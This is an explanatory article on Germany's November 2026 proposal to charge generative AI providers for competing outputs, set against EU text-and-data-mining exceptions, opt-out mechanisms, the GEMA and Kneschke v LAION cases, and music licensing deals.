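# Germany's 2026 proposal to charge for generative AI outputs and the EU text-and-data-mining rules

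## How does generative AI use protected works, and what does EU copyright law control?

Generative AI systems produce text, images, music and video in response to users' requests. Developers build them by running software over enormous collections of existing material, much of it under copyright, such as novels, newspaper articles, photographs and songs. European Union law has so far dealt mainly with the copying done to build these systems. In November 2026 the German government proposed that providers should also pay when their systems generate content in the EU that competes with human work. Judging that proposal requires knowing when copying happens and what copyright covers.

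### One lyric, from web page to chatbot

GEMA, the German organisation that manages music rights for songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in Munich over nine song lyrics, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos". The Munich Regional Court I largely agreed with GEMA, and OpenAI's appeal is pending. The judgment, LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), traces the use of the lyrics step by step, in unusual detail. Neither side disputed that the lyrics were in the training data.

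First, a crawler (a program that fetches web pages automatically) typically downloads a page where somebody has posted the song's lyrics, leaving a copy on the developer's servers. Software then converts the page to plain text, cuts the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and gives each token a number, so the lyrics become a sequence of integers. This changes little for copyright purposes, because a copy in another format is still a copy. The court pointed to the digitising of a printed work and the compression of music into an MP3 file.

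Then the developer trains the model. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, used to predict the next token from the tokens before it. During training, software works through the whole collection of text, repeatedly comparing the model's prediction with the actual next token and adjusting the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Later the developer adjusts the weights again, using sample questions with ideal answers and ratings from people who compare answers for clarity or politeness. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, says in a non-binding opinion that using works for training involves acts of reproduction, the legal term for copying (Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*).

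Most texts used in training make only a faint contribution to the general patterns a model learns, such as which words go together or how a chorus tends to run. The trained model contains no file with the lyric of "Atemlos" in it. For some texts, though, the weights become so specific that the model can reproduce the original. Researchers call this memorisation and suspect that repetition is a main cause. A hit song is a likely candidate because its words appear on many websites.

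How common memorisation is depends on the work and the model. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) used 200 books to test 14 models that anyone can download. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This meant multiplying the probabilities of the individual tokens, so even if the model gives each correct token a 90% chance, the whole passage has a chance of only about 0.5%. The researchers counted anything above 0.1% as evidence of memorisation, since text that a model has not memorised almost never scores so high. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first *Harry Potter* novel so completely that the researchers could regenerate nearly all of it from its opening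 words. The books came from a pirated collection that several developers are known to have used, and the models were not commercial chatbots, so the results are a poor guide to how much a current product retains. They do make it hard to argue either that models are simply stores of copies or that they contain no copies.

It is contested whether a memorised text inside a model legally counts as a copy. LG München I held that the nine lyrics do, even though nobody can point to where in the model a lyric is stored. As for the general patterns in a model, Martin Senftleben, a professor of intellectual property law in Amsterdam, thinks they can hardly be treated as infringing copies of the works they came from (Senftleben (2026), in *Wege zur KI-Grundvergütung für Kreative*).

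The last stage is generation. GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot simple questions requesting the lyrics of each song. The system splits a question into tokens, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the system picks one, usually with a little randomness so that answers vary. The system adds that token to the text and repeats the prediction until the answer is complete. With web search switched off, the chatbot returned the lyrics in recognisable though partly altered form. This created another copy, on the user's screen and in the stored chat history.

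Many chatbots also search the web while they answer. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), an Advocate General's opinion to the Court of Justice of the European Union, describes how Google's Gemini chatbot improves its replies by fetching online material, often press articles, in real time. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, can produce copies of a text that was never in the training data. It matters most to news publishers.

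### Expression, style and competition

Copyright protects works, which EU law defines the same way for all member states. A work must be the author's own original creation, and only the elements that express that creation are protected. An author's choice, order and combination of words can qualify, though single words do not. The lyrics of "Atemlos" are therefore a work, but anyone may use the idea of a breathless night out or the style of Schlager, a German pop genre.

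To decide whether an output infringes, a court checks whether it contains recognisable original elements of the earlier work. The match need not be exact. LG München I found infringement even though the chatbot had invented parts of some lyrics, because enough of each original was still recognisable. If a user instead asks for a cheerful Schlager lyric about a summer night in Hamburg, the output may draw heavily on the thousands of lyrics in the training data without containing a recognisable element of any of them. In that case, no songwriter can object to the output under existing copyright law.

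It can still take work away from a songwriter. In a second case that GEMA brought, LG München I (2026) recorded that Suno, an American service that generates finished songs from short descriptions, offered 500 songs a month for 10 dollars, or two cents a song, with permission to use them commercially. GEMA (2026), in a statement to the German parliament's culture committee, cited the streaming service Deezer, which put the share of fully AI-generated tracks at about 39% of everything uploaded to it. That share shows how cheap it has become to offer substitutes in bulk, though it counts uploads rather than listens, and a track that nobody plays takes little from anyone.

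Public argument often confuses memorisation, extraction and market competition. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, uses "memorisation" only for what a model's weights contain and "extraction" only for what comes out. To count as extraction, a match must normally run to at least 50 tokens, or roughly 37 words, and must not simply echo the prompt, because a chatbot can repeat a sentence the user has just typed without having been trained on it. Evidence of memorisation does not show whether a copy could replace the original on the market. GEMA's concern about competition also covers outputs that do not copy anyone's work.

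A payment on outputs is unusual because copyright normally requires payment for using somebody's expression, and a new lyric in a familiar style uses nobody's expression in the legal sense. A human songwriter who has listened to Schlager for thirty years owes nothing for absorbing the genre. GEMA argues that AI-generated content could not exist without human works and then competes with them. That is an argument for a new rule. Senftleben, who favours such a payment, accepts that it needs its own legal basis because copyright does not protect ideas or styles.

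### Permission, exceptions and payment

Lawmakers have three main tools for dealing with the use of a work, and they differ in who can refuse and who gets paid.

An exclusive right means that others need the rights holder's permission, called a licence. For example, a company that wants to print the words of Rolf Zuckowski's birthday song "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist" on greeting cards needs a licence, and the rights holder can set a price or refuse. In EU law, the exclusive rights include copying a work and making it available to the public online.

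When a copyright exception applies, a work can be used without the rights holder's permission. German law, for example, allows a family photograph taken in a café to include a poster on the wall, as long as the poster is incidental to the picture. OpenAI tried to rely on that rule in Munich, arguing that nine lyrics were incidental to its whole training collection. The court rejected the argument because the collection was not itself a work to which the lyrics could be incidental. The exception for text and data mining is more important for AI. It permits copying for automated analysis unless the rights holder has objected, though an objection does not prevent copying for scientific research. Unlike some exceptions, it does not require payment to the rights holder.

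A remuneration claim entitles its holder to payment but not to forbid the use. For example, when a radio station plays a commercially released recording, EU law does not give the performers and the record company a right to forbid the broadcast, but the station must pay them equitable remuneration. The songwriter has a stronger right, because the station needs a licence for the song itself. Senftleben takes the rule for performers and record companies as a model for a payment on AI outputs. An exclusive right gives its holder more bargaining power, because someone who can refuse may hold out for a better offer, whereas the holder of a remuneration claim depends on a tariff, or on a court or arbitrator if the two sides cannot agree on one. An author who objects to AI on principle also cannot use a remuneration claim to keep a work out of it.

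Collecting societies exist because broadcasters and songwriters could not negotiate a licence for each song. Composers, lyricists and publishers entrust their rights to GEMA, which licenses broadcasters, concert halls and online services, collects the fees and distributes them to its members. VG Wort does similar work for writers. By law, only a collecting society can collect on certain remuneration claims. A radio station can report what it played so that the society knows whom to pay, but an AI-generated song in a general style doesn't come with a list of people to pay.

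### Which country's law, and who writes it

Copyright is territorial. "Atemlos" has a separate copyright in each country, such as Germany, France and the United States, and each covers acts done in that country. Collecting societies therefore have partners abroad. GEMA offers its online repertoire across Europe together with its British and Swedish counterparts, PRS for Music and STIM, and has a reciprocal agreement with the Harry Fox Agency in the United States.

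Copyright is territorial, so the German reproduction right does not help rightsholders if AI training takes place in a country whose law permits the copying. Suno trained its models in the United States on millions of complete recordings, but for users in Germany it stored the model on German servers and delivered the generated songs there. The order that LG München I made against the company in July 2026 therefore lists the acts separately: copying for training in the United States, storage in the model in Germany, and then the public offer and the outputs. The court could rule on the American copying because territoriality determines which country's law applies to an act and does not by itself prevent a court elsewhere from hearing the case. Senftleben sees a practical advantage in attaching payment to outputs, since a system generates them for users in every country where its provider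 offers it, wherever the training took place.

EU legislation has brought the member states' separate copyright laws closer together. It comes in two main forms, regulations and directives. A regulation, such as the AI Act, applies directly in every member state. The Munich court applied an EU regulation when it determined that German law governed GEMA's copyright claims against OpenAI. A directive sets out a result that each state must reach by passing or amending its own law, and most EU copyright law takes this form. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* (Meese, 2025) traces two of the German provisions in the lyrics case to EU directives. Section 16 of the German Copyright Act, on copying, implements a 2001 directive. Section 44b, on text and data mining, implements Article 4 of Directive (EU) 2019/790 on copyright in the Digital Single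 Market (the 2019 Copyright Directive). National courts must read such provisions in line with the directive behind them, and they can ask the Court of Justice what the directive means.

A national government cannot change an EU directive alone. The European Commission, the EU's executive, must propose the change, and the directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, must then agree on a text. On copyright, the Council normally decides by qualified majority, which requires at least 55% of member states representing at least 65% of the EU's population, so Germany cannot pass or block a measure by itself. The procedure is also slow. The Commission proposed what became the 2019 Copyright Directive in September 2016, Parliament and the Council adopted it in April 2019, and member states had until June 2021 to write it into national law.

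## What did Germany propose in November 2026?

Germany made its proposal before that procedure had formally begun. The Commission had asked for views on copyright but had not drafted any legislation, and the German paper is one of the responses it received. The paper is a negotiating position, not a bill, so nobody has to pay anything under it. The government can still change its position once the Commission presents a text.

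### A speech and an unpublished paper

Stefanie Hubig, the federal justice minister, outlined the idea on 9 November 2026 at the 14th copyright conference in Berlin. In *KI Newsletter #31* (2026), from the photographers' association FREELENS, Marco Urban compares this annual event to a national party conference for copyright. Hubig could expect a sympathetic audience. The organiser represents about 140,000 authors and performers, according to Initiative Urheberrecht's press release *Welttag des Buches und des Urheberrechts am 23. April 2026* (2026).

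On 27 November the news agency dpa reported on the government's written answer to the Commission, after obtaining a copy. The opening of the agency's report, carried in DER AKTIONÄR's *Bundesregierung will KI-Anbieter zur Kasse bitten* (2026), describes a new European remuneration model. A week earlier, Germany and 14 other member states had called on the Commission to propose new rules, according to Hesse's *KI und Urheberrecht* (2026).

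The paper carries more political weight than the speech, because Hubig spoke as one minister, while the paper is in the name of the whole government. Ministries that give affordable AI priority over songwriters' incomes presumably accepted at least its outline.

According to Cornelißen (2026), *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output*, the government had not published the paper by 28 November. Other outlets ran or retold dpa's report, so their agreement on the details is not independent confirmation. Some points come only from Hubig's speech, and the paper's final wording may differ on them.

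### What providers would pay for

Providers of generative AI services would pay when their systems produce content that competes with works made by people. The summary of *Kommt ein EU-Vergütungsmodell?* (Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten) mentions texts, music and videos. *Bundesregierung will Suno & Co für generierte Musik zur Kasse bitten* (Schwarzkopp, 2026) includes Suno, Udio and Google's Lyria among the music services covered. The stated aim is to give rights holders a fair share of the value that AI use creates in the EU.

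The money would go through collecting societies to rights holders. The digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, had put forward a different idea in October. He wants to tax AI revenue in Germany and spend the proceeds on restructuring the labour market, according to *Digitalminister will KI-Umsätze besteuern* (2026). Such a tax would give authors no claim to the money.

Hubig's legal reason for tying payment to the generation of content was that EU law applies to content generated in the EU, wherever the developer trained the model. In Hubig's view, a rule that covers only training does not reach far enough. Hubig pointed to the Suno case, in which the Munich court applied American law to the training in the United States.

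Cornelißen adds that a rights holder who sues over training must prove the developer used the work, which is usually possible only if the work is recognisable in an output. GEMA could prove this because ChatGPT reproduced famous lyrics almost word for word. But a novelist whose books helped a model learn how dialogue works will probably never find a recognisable sentence from them in its outputs.

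Hubig therefore wants payment to be due "regardless of whether works are recognisable in the output". The Schlager lyric about a summer night in Hamburg would count, even though it infringes nobody's copyright, because a system generated it and, according to press reports of the written statement, it competes with human work. The published quotations from the speech do not include the condition about competition, and the press reports of the statement do not repeat the phrase about recognisable works. The two positions are compatible, but combining them is an inference.

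The available accounts don't define where generation happens when, for example, a user in Vienna asks for a song and a computer in Virginia generates it. If the computer's location counts, a provider could avoid the payment by moving its servers, whereas if the user's location counts, it would have to withdraw the service from the EU. Hubig wants to cover models from anywhere in the world, which suggests that the user's location would count.

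Robert Staats, an executive board member of VG Wort, had already proposed a similar payment, as his personal view, at the 2025 conference, where an official from the justice ministry sat on the next panel (Initiative Urheberrecht, 2025). Cornelißen finds no proof that the government took the idea from the collecting societies, but notes that they advocated it early and would gain a large new source of income to administer.

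### Two routes to payment

Only rights holders who make their works available for AI training free of charge would receive a share, and they would have no say over how their works are used. Those who object could refuse and continue to negotiate their own licences with AI companies, but they would have no guaranteed income.

A crime novelist, for example, might not opt her books out of text and data mining (TDM). Developers could then copy them for training without asking or paying her, as the TDM exception already allows. Later, someone in Lyon asks a chatbot for a detective story and reads it instead of buying a paperback. Under the proposal, the chatbot's provider would owe money for generating the story. The provider would pay a collecting society, and the novelist's share would presumably reach her through VG Wort, after a deduction for administrative costs. She would not need to show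 that the story resembled her books.

It is less clear whether she would need to show that a developer had used her books. If leaving them open is enough, a novel that no model has ever processed would also qualify. If she must prove use, she would face the same difficulty that makes lawsuits over training so hard. Many publishers also control the digital rights to their authors' books, and one might opt out for its entire list against some authors' wishes. The reports refer to rights holders without explaining whose decision would count.

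A record company that opts out for its whole catalogue would take the individual route, so a developer would need a licence from the company to use its recordings for commercial training. Schwarzkopp cites Warner Music's deal with Suno and Universal Music's with Udio as examples. Both deals also settled lawsuits, which gave the labels leverage, but very few rights holders can afford such lawsuits. The record company would get nothing from the collecting society, even if AI songs took listeners away from its artists. If its negotiations failed, it would have no income from AI.

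Recorded music makes the choice harder still, because the songwriter and the record company hold separate rights in the same track. If the company reserves its rights in the recording but the songwriter does not reserve rights in the song, a developer could not rely on the general exception to copy that recording. The songwriter should arguably still qualify for the payment, having done everything the rule requires, but the reports do not cover works with several rights holders.

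The collective route looks attractive to the novelist at almost any rate of payment, because she receives nothing at present and hardly any AI company will negotiate with a single author. The policy organisation Open Future similarly observes in *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) that what licensing there is takes place between the largest developers and the largest rights holders. A major label would weigh its collective share against the price of a private deal and the control it would give up.

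The appeal of the collective route would depend partly on whether opt-outs reduced the total that providers owe. Suppose, with invented figures, that providers owed €50 million a year and 100,000 rights holders qualified, for an average of €500 each. If half of them opted out and the total stayed the same, the average would rise to €1,000, which might tempt some of them back. If the total also fell by half, the average would stay at €500 and there would be no such incentive to return. Providers would then owe less in total but need more private licences.

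The eligibility rule fits poorly with the argument about competition. An AI song can displace the work of a musician who opted out as easily as the work of one who did not, but only the musician who did not opt out would be paid. If the payment compensates for competition, both have a case for it. The rule makes more sense as an exchange, in which rights holders give developers free access to their works and later share in the revenue. This also fits the consultation that Open Future answered, very probably the same one, in which the Commission says it wants better pay for creators and easier access to protected material for AI providers.

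Some authors' groups want an opt-in system as well as a payment on outputs. Initiative Urheberrecht asked for both in a statement to the German parliament in February 2026. Under its proposal, developers would need permission before training on a work or using it to run an AI system. The federal government's plan includes the payment but keeps the opt-out, so developers could use a work unless its author opts out. Authors would have to choose between control over training and a share of the output money.

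### Proof of compliance and opt-outs that can be checked

The government also wants every provider that offers a model on the EU market to prove that it complied with EU copyright law, wherever the training took place. At present, rights holders are mainly responsible for finding out whether a provider complied. A company that trained a model in California would have to show, for example, that it had respected opt-outs that are valid under EU law, even if American law allowed it to ignore them.

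This part of the proposal matters most to those who choose the individual route. The record company's opt-out gives it little protection if a developer can train on the recordings abroad and then sell the service in Europe. The novelist gains less from this part because she has allowed the training.

The proposal may come too late for existing models. Schwarzkopp suspects that the situation can no longer be reversed because tools such as Suno are already widely used. A developer cannot simply remove one catalogue from a trained model, and a company that kept poor records may not know exactly what its model was trained on. The press accounts do not mention a transition period for older models or the consequences for a provider that failed to produce the proof. Excluding such a provider from the market would be a powerful threat, but its European customers would lose the service.

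Germany also proposed making it easier to opt out and letting rights holders check whether developers have respected their objections. With a single register, for example, an illustrator would not have to object separately on every website that shows her pictures. Checking would require information from the developer, because an illustrator cannot tell whether a crawler downloaded a picture or whether the developer later used it for training. The reports mention neither a register nor a specific method of checking.

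Easier opt-outs could also undermine the collective scheme. Many rights holders already reserve their rights, often as a precaution. If opting out took one click and the new payment were small, few might remain eligible for it. To stay in the scheme, they would have to value the payment more than the chance of a licence.

### News media and the cost of AI

A separate part of the paper deals with news media. When AI systems summarise current articles, publishers lose visitors as well as advertising and subscription income. The government wants an examination of whether EU copyright law has gaps here and whether publishers can enforce the press publishers' right. This falls well short of the payment it favours for competing outputs. News summaries might also count as competing outputs, so publishers could fall under both parts, but the accounts do not say how the two relate.

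The government itself warns that new rules could make foundation models, the large models on which companies build many different products, more expensive or less available in the EU. It is not clear from the reports whether the warning concerns the payment, the duty to prove compliance or any new regulation, but it could easily apply to both the payment and the duty. Cornelißen expects providers to pass the cost of the payment on to their customers. A provider with little business in Europe might prefer not to offer its model there, especially if it first had to reconstruct the history of its training data.

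In February 2026 the internet industry association eco, which opposes new rules, told a working group of the federal and state governments that existing EU copyright law was already a balanced basis. Its submission, *Stellungnahme zum Fragenkatalog der Bund-Länder-Arbeitsgruppe „KI und Urheberrecht“* (2026), answers a question about enforcing and exploiting the rights of authors and publishers. The warning about costs shows the government takes part of the industry's concern seriously. The press accounts contain no estimate of how much prices might rise, so nobody can yet weigh that cost against the income for rights holders.

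### What the proposal leaves undefined

The reports give neither a rate nor the base it would apply to. A provider might pay a percentage of its revenue, a sum for each user, or a fee for each song or text. These options would affect companies very differently. A free chatbot with millions of users earns little from them but generates large amounts of text, while a specialised music service earns most of its money from the outputs that GEMA complains about.

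The test of competition is the largest gap, because it determines how much of the AI industry the payment would cover. A song that a café plays instead of licensed music plainly competes with human work. A comic verse for an aunt's birthday probably does not, unless it replaces a card the user would have bought. An output can also start competing later, for example if a user generates a tune for fun and releases it commercially a month afterwards. The provider cannot know this when its system generates the tune. A workable rule would probably have to classify whole types of content or service, even though this will misclassify some outputs.

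Cornelißen considers it completely unclear whether AI-generated code or a list of software test cases would count as competing with human works. On a literal reading, AI-generated code does compete, because EU law protects programs as literary works and it can replace work that a programmer would have done for pay. The German debate, however, has been about writers, musicians and the media. If code were included, the payment would extend to software companies that have never thought of themselves as competitors of GEMA's members, and somebody would have to decide which programmers were entitled to a share.

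It is also unclear who would decide disputes. Providers and collecting societies could disagree about the tariff, and in Germany such disputes normally go first to an arbitration board at the patent office and then to the courts. Other member states have their own procedures, so a provider active across the EU might face 27 different proceedings over the same service unless the legislation created a common one. Someone would also have to resolve disagreements between rights holders and collecting societies over eligibility, for instance when a publisher's website carries an opt-out that the author never asked for.

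## How does the EU's opt-out and licensing system work, and whom does it pay?

Germany's plan keeps the opt-out that EU law already gives rights holders but changes what happens to those who don't use it, who currently receive nothing. To get money from an AI developer today, a rights holder must first opt out in a machine-readable form and then find a developer who needs the work enough to pay for it. The 2019 Copyright Directive regulates the opt-out but leaves licensing to the market.

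### Two exceptions for text and data mining

Text and data mining began as a research method. A team of biologists might have a computer search 100,000 papers for links between a gene and a disease, which means copying all of them even though nobody will read the copies. Some scholars thought copyright should not cover such copying because it does not exploit a work's expressive content. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* explains that the EU legislature wrote an explicit exception to provide legal certainty. The Commission's draft covered only non-commercial research. More than three years before ChatGPT's release, negotiators added the broader exception that AI companies now rely on.

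Article 2(2) defines text and data mining as any automated way of analysing digital text or data to produce information, such as patterns, trends and correlations. The definition does not limit who does the analysing or what they do with the information afterwards.

Article 3 lets universities, other research organisations, libraries and museums copy works they have lawful access to, in order to mine them for scientific research. Rights holders cannot opt out, and a contract term that forbids such mining is unenforceable. The institutions may keep the copies in secure storage for research, including so that others can verify the results.

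Article 4 applies to everyone else, including companies. A developer may copy lawfully accessible works unless the rights holder has opted out, and may keep the copies only as long as the mining requires. Article 4 also covers computer programs, which Article 3 does not. Both articles permit copying only for analysis, so neither covers a chatbot giving a user the lyrics of "Atemlos".

A web page that anyone can open is lawfully accessible, and so is a paywalled article for a subscriber. According to KIberblick's *EuGH-Gutachten* (2026), Advocate General Szpunar does not consider access lawful if it is gained by getting around technical barriers or if the source is obviously illegal, such as a pirate site. On that reading, a developer could not use the exception for the pirated book collection that Cooper and colleagues used in their memorisation tests.

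The limit on keeping copies is much vaguer. Germany's version requires the user to delete them once they are no longer needed for mining, but a company that trains a new model every few months can argue that it always needs its collection.

Germany put the general rule in Section 44b of its Copyright Act and the research rule in Section 60d. CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026) reproduces most of both sections in a translated court notice. Article 4 gives machine-readable means as an example of an appropriate way to reserve rights online, but under Section 44b, a reservation for works accessible online is effective only if it is machine-readable.

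Neither Article 4 nor Section 44b provides for payment when a rights holder stays silent. A novelist who has never heard of the rule in effect lets every developer use, for free, any of their work that it can lawfully access. The legislature chose this deliberately, according to a Hamburg appeal court ruling quoted in heise's *AI Training*. Under the directive's recitals, the explanatory passages before its articles, member states should not provide compensation for either exception, on the grounds that mining by research bodies does rights holders very little harm. That reasoning is plausible for the biologists but doesn't clearly extend to a company that trains a commercial song generator, a gap the German proposal would close.

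### How a machine reads a reservation

The oldest tool is robots.txt, a text file at the top level of a website that lists, by crawler name, which parts of the site each crawler may fetch. A newspaper that wants to stay in search results but out of AI training must find the name of each company's training crawler, add a rule for it, and watch for new companies. Google provides a separate name, Google-Extended, that a site can block to refuse AI training without disappearing from Google Search.

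A photographer can also write the reservation into an image file's metadata, so that it stays with the picture. Website terms are a third option. The directive's recitals mention both metadata and website terms, but do not explain how a crawler should interpret a legal clause written for people. According to KIberblick, Szpunar thinks robots.txt and Google-Extended are suitable, and that even website terms may be enough if current crawlers can reliably interpret them.

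Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced on 30 October 2026 that they would recognise one shared robots.txt rule for AI training. Kevin Kelley of Anthropic drafted the rule and submitted it that day to the IETF, which develops internet standards. According to Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, a website adds a group of rules under a fixed name and uses the ordinary commands to allow or disallow each part of the site. A company could therefore exclude its articles from training but allow its press kit. Existing rules do not carry over, so even a publisher that blocked all crawlers from its whole site years ago would still have to add the new group.

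None of the three companies was following the rule when they announced it, and they plan to apply it in different ways, according to Southern (2026), in *Google, Microsoft & OpenAI Plan To Honor Shared AI Training Opt-Out*. Anthropic also supports it, but the four companies have given different timelines and compliance is voluntary, according to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*. In the EU, however, if a court finds that the opt-out signal is a valid reservation under Article 4, a company that ignores it loses the text-and-data-mining exception and is copying without permission.

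### Kneschke v LAION

Robert Kneschke, a German stock photographer, brought the case that has tested these rules most thoroughly. He sued LAION, a non-profit association in Hamburg that published a free dataset of 5.85 billion image-text pairs. The dataset contains links to pictures and their descriptions, but not the pictures themselves.

LAION started from an American list of image addresses and descriptions. In the second half of 2021 it downloaded the images, including a preview of one of Kneschke's photographs from a picture agency's website. It then used software to check how well each description matched its image and discarded the poor matches. The agency's terms prohibited access by "automated programs, applets, bots or the like".

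The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the claim in September 2024 under the research rule. It held that making a dataset to give it away is non-commercial, whatever companies later do with it (translated in Pesch, 2025, *The case of LAION*). The court doubted that the general exception would have helped LAION, because modern AI can understand a prohibition written in ordinary language.

The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg rejected Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025 and went further, finding that both exceptions applied. The court reasoned that checking whether a picture matches its description produces information, so this was data mining regardless of what anyone did with the dataset later. The agency's reservation counted as Kneschke's own because the agency was marketing the picture for him, but it was not machine-readable. On the research exception, the judges added that no private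 company had a decisive influence on LAION, according to the court's press release.

The ruling on machine-readability matters most for other rights holders. Software must be able to capture and interpret the text of a reservation so that an automated process can exclude the protected material. Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2* summarizes this as requiring the reservation to be actionable. The agency's terms banned bots but did not mention data mining, so a machine would have had to infer that the ban covered it. Kneschke could not prove that technology capable of this was widely available in late 2021, as Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)* explains.

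Because the court judged the clause by the technology of 2021, the same clause might be a valid opt-out today. Language models can now read website terms easily, so a company that sells one would have some trouble arguing that software cannot understand the clause. But reading the terms of every website takes more work than checking one small file, and the Hamburg judgment does not settle how much effort a developer must make.

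Other courts have applied different standards. In 2024, an Amsterdam court required that automated systems be able to detect and process a reservation in practice. In October 2025, a Danish court accepted a prohibition in an ordinary web page, which comes close to treating anything online as machine-readable. Neither case was about AI training, but a publisher with readers in all three countries cannot be sure that one notice works in each of them.

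Kneschke appealed again, and the Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026. His lawyer argued that mining means evaluating large amounts of data, whereas LAION had compared one picture with one description at a time. LAION's lawyer called the process a textbook example of data mining, according to Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*. Kneschke's argument about quantity looks weak, because Section 44b expressly includes the analysis of a single work. The presiding judge said the court would have to refer any open question about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice, which could delay a result considerably. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026) gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision.

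### Why opting out often fails

A robots.txt file applies only to its own website, but a work usually exists in many places. The lyricist of a hit song can block crawlers on her own site but not on the hundreds of lyrics sites and fan pages that carry the same words. A reservation can also be embedded in a file's metadata, but many platforms strip metadata out when a user uploads a picture, and a screenshot doesn't copy it. It is also unclear whether a reservation on one site covers a copy that somebody else posted without one. If the copy is unauthorised, the rights holder can argue that it was never lawfully accessible, but a crawler's operator can't easily tell which copies are unauthorised.

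Opting out also comes too late for many works. LAION downloaded Kneschke's picture within months of the German rule taking effect in June 2021, when few photographers had reason to think about AI training. A reservation made today affects future crawls but does not change existing models.

Rights holders can rarely check whether developers comply. A website's logs can identify crawlers that declare themselves, but not crawlers disguised as human visitors or developers that got the same text from a third party's dataset. Szpunar refers rights holders to the summaries of training data that the AI Act requires. These can show that a developer used a certain kind of source, but will seldom show whether it used a particular photograph.

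*Key Issues* (2026), a submission from Creative Commons, the organisation behind the free licences of that name, says that there is no agreed standard for opt-outs and that developers do not respect existing tools such as robots.txt. It gives no figures, so the extent of non-compliance is uncertain. It also acknowledges that even careful developers struggle to establish who owns a work and whether the owner has reserved the rights to it. Creative Commons wants a common standard and an EU register of opt-outs. A register organised by work could cover copies on other sites, if software can recognise altered or partial copies.

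The Commission has begun work on a list of accepted opt-out methods, which it plans to publish and update at least every two years. Until January 2026, it consulted the industry and rights holders on which protocols AI providers should have to follow, according to CMS's *AI Training vs Copyright* (2026). *Copyright & AI* (Wham, 2026), a post on a blog of the technology industry association CCIA, warns that mandatory but ineffective mechanisms would make AI development in Europe harder and more expensive, and favours international standards. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief that Meta paid for, defends the opt-out model but concludes that it needs standardised, machine-readable opt-outs to work.

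There is wide agreement that the present arrangements are inadequate. A better standard would probably help, but rights holders would still bear the risk of mistakes. Developers can use a work for free unless its rights holder opts out, so if a reservation is lost or a clause goes unread, the developer pays the rights holder nothing unless somebody finds out and sues.

### Does the exception cover generative AI at all?

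The rules described so far apply to training a generative model only if training is a form of text and data mining, which many rights holders deny. If they are right, developers need a licence for every protected work they use, whether or not its rights holder has opted out.

The wording favours developers because training is automated, analyses text in digital form, and extracts largely information about patterns. The AI Act also supports this reading. It requires providers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs under Article 4, which would make little sense if Article 4 did not apply to training. The Hamburg Regional Court used this argument in 2024, according to *Landmark Court Decision in the EU*.

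Opponents reply that the legislature meant the exception for uses like the biologists' search for facts about a gene, not for building a machine that writes songs. They argue that a generative model takes in the expression of works as well as information about them, and then uses that expression for the same purpose as the originals. The directive's history gives this some support, since nobody in 2019 was debating a service that produces 500 songs for ten dollars. But the negotiators extended the exception to commercial users and chose an open definition knowing that technology would change.

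The opponents' best argument comes from the three-step test, a general limit on copyright exceptions in EU law. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably prejudice the rights holder's legitimate interests. Kneschke argued that mining for AI fails this test because the resulting systems can replace authors in many cases, or compete with them at no charge. The Hungarian publisher Like Company similarly told the Court of Justice that training on its articles causes economic harm and therefore falls outside the exception. It added that the training was not for scientific research, according to Mondaq's *CJEU to rule on AI chatbots and copyright in landmark case*. This second point is weak because Article 4 does not require a research purpose.

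Szpunar considered the three-step test in the same case and concluded that it does not require a narrower reading of the exception. He thinks the exception generally permits training. His view is not binding, and he described parts of it as provisional. He also advised the court not to answer the question, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The judges are deliberating and may follow that advice, which would leave the issue open for years. The European Copyright Society, a group of independent scholars, has urged them to define carefully what training is permitted.

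National rulings have also not settled whether the text-and-data-mining exception covers AI training. The Hamburg appeal court found no undue harm to Kneschke, but the case concerned a check of picture descriptions. The court said it did not matter whether training a model would also be data mining. The Munich regional court (LG München I) ruled that the exception does not cover memorised lyrics. In May 2026, the German research network's legal newsletter carried an article on the uncertainty that recent case law had created about the legality of training (DFN, 2026).

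Still, the developers have the better case under the current text. Competition from outputs is a real harm, but it comes from what the finished system produces, and the three-step test is an awkward way to address it. If the harm is too great, the exception no longer covers the copying, and nobody is paid until a licence is agreed. The German proposal instead treats the copying as allowed under Article 4 and would charge for outputs, where the competition occurs. If the Court of Justice unexpectedly ruled that the exception does not cover training, the proposal would lose much of its point, because rights holders would no longer give up any rights by not opting out.

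### The licensing market

Rights holders earn nothing from an opt-out alone. Its economic purpose is to restore their power to refuse, so that a developer who wants the work has to negotiate. Biga acknowledges a trade-off, in which easier access to training data means a smaller direct benefit to its owners. He thinks the economic gains from easier access deserve more weight, and he notes that copyright still applies to what a system generates, though that helps rights holders only when an output contains recognisable elements of their work.

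Powerful rights holders can negotiate some control over outputs as well as money, as two major music labels did in late 2025. A collective payment would not give them that control. In October, Universal Music and Udio announced a deal for a subscription service trained on licensed music, in which users' creations stay inside the service. In November, Warner Music and Suno announced a deal in which Suno agreed to replace its existing models with licensed ones and to limit downloads of generated songs. Warner said that artists and songwriters could choose whether Suno may use their names, voices and compositions. Neither label published the price of its deal.

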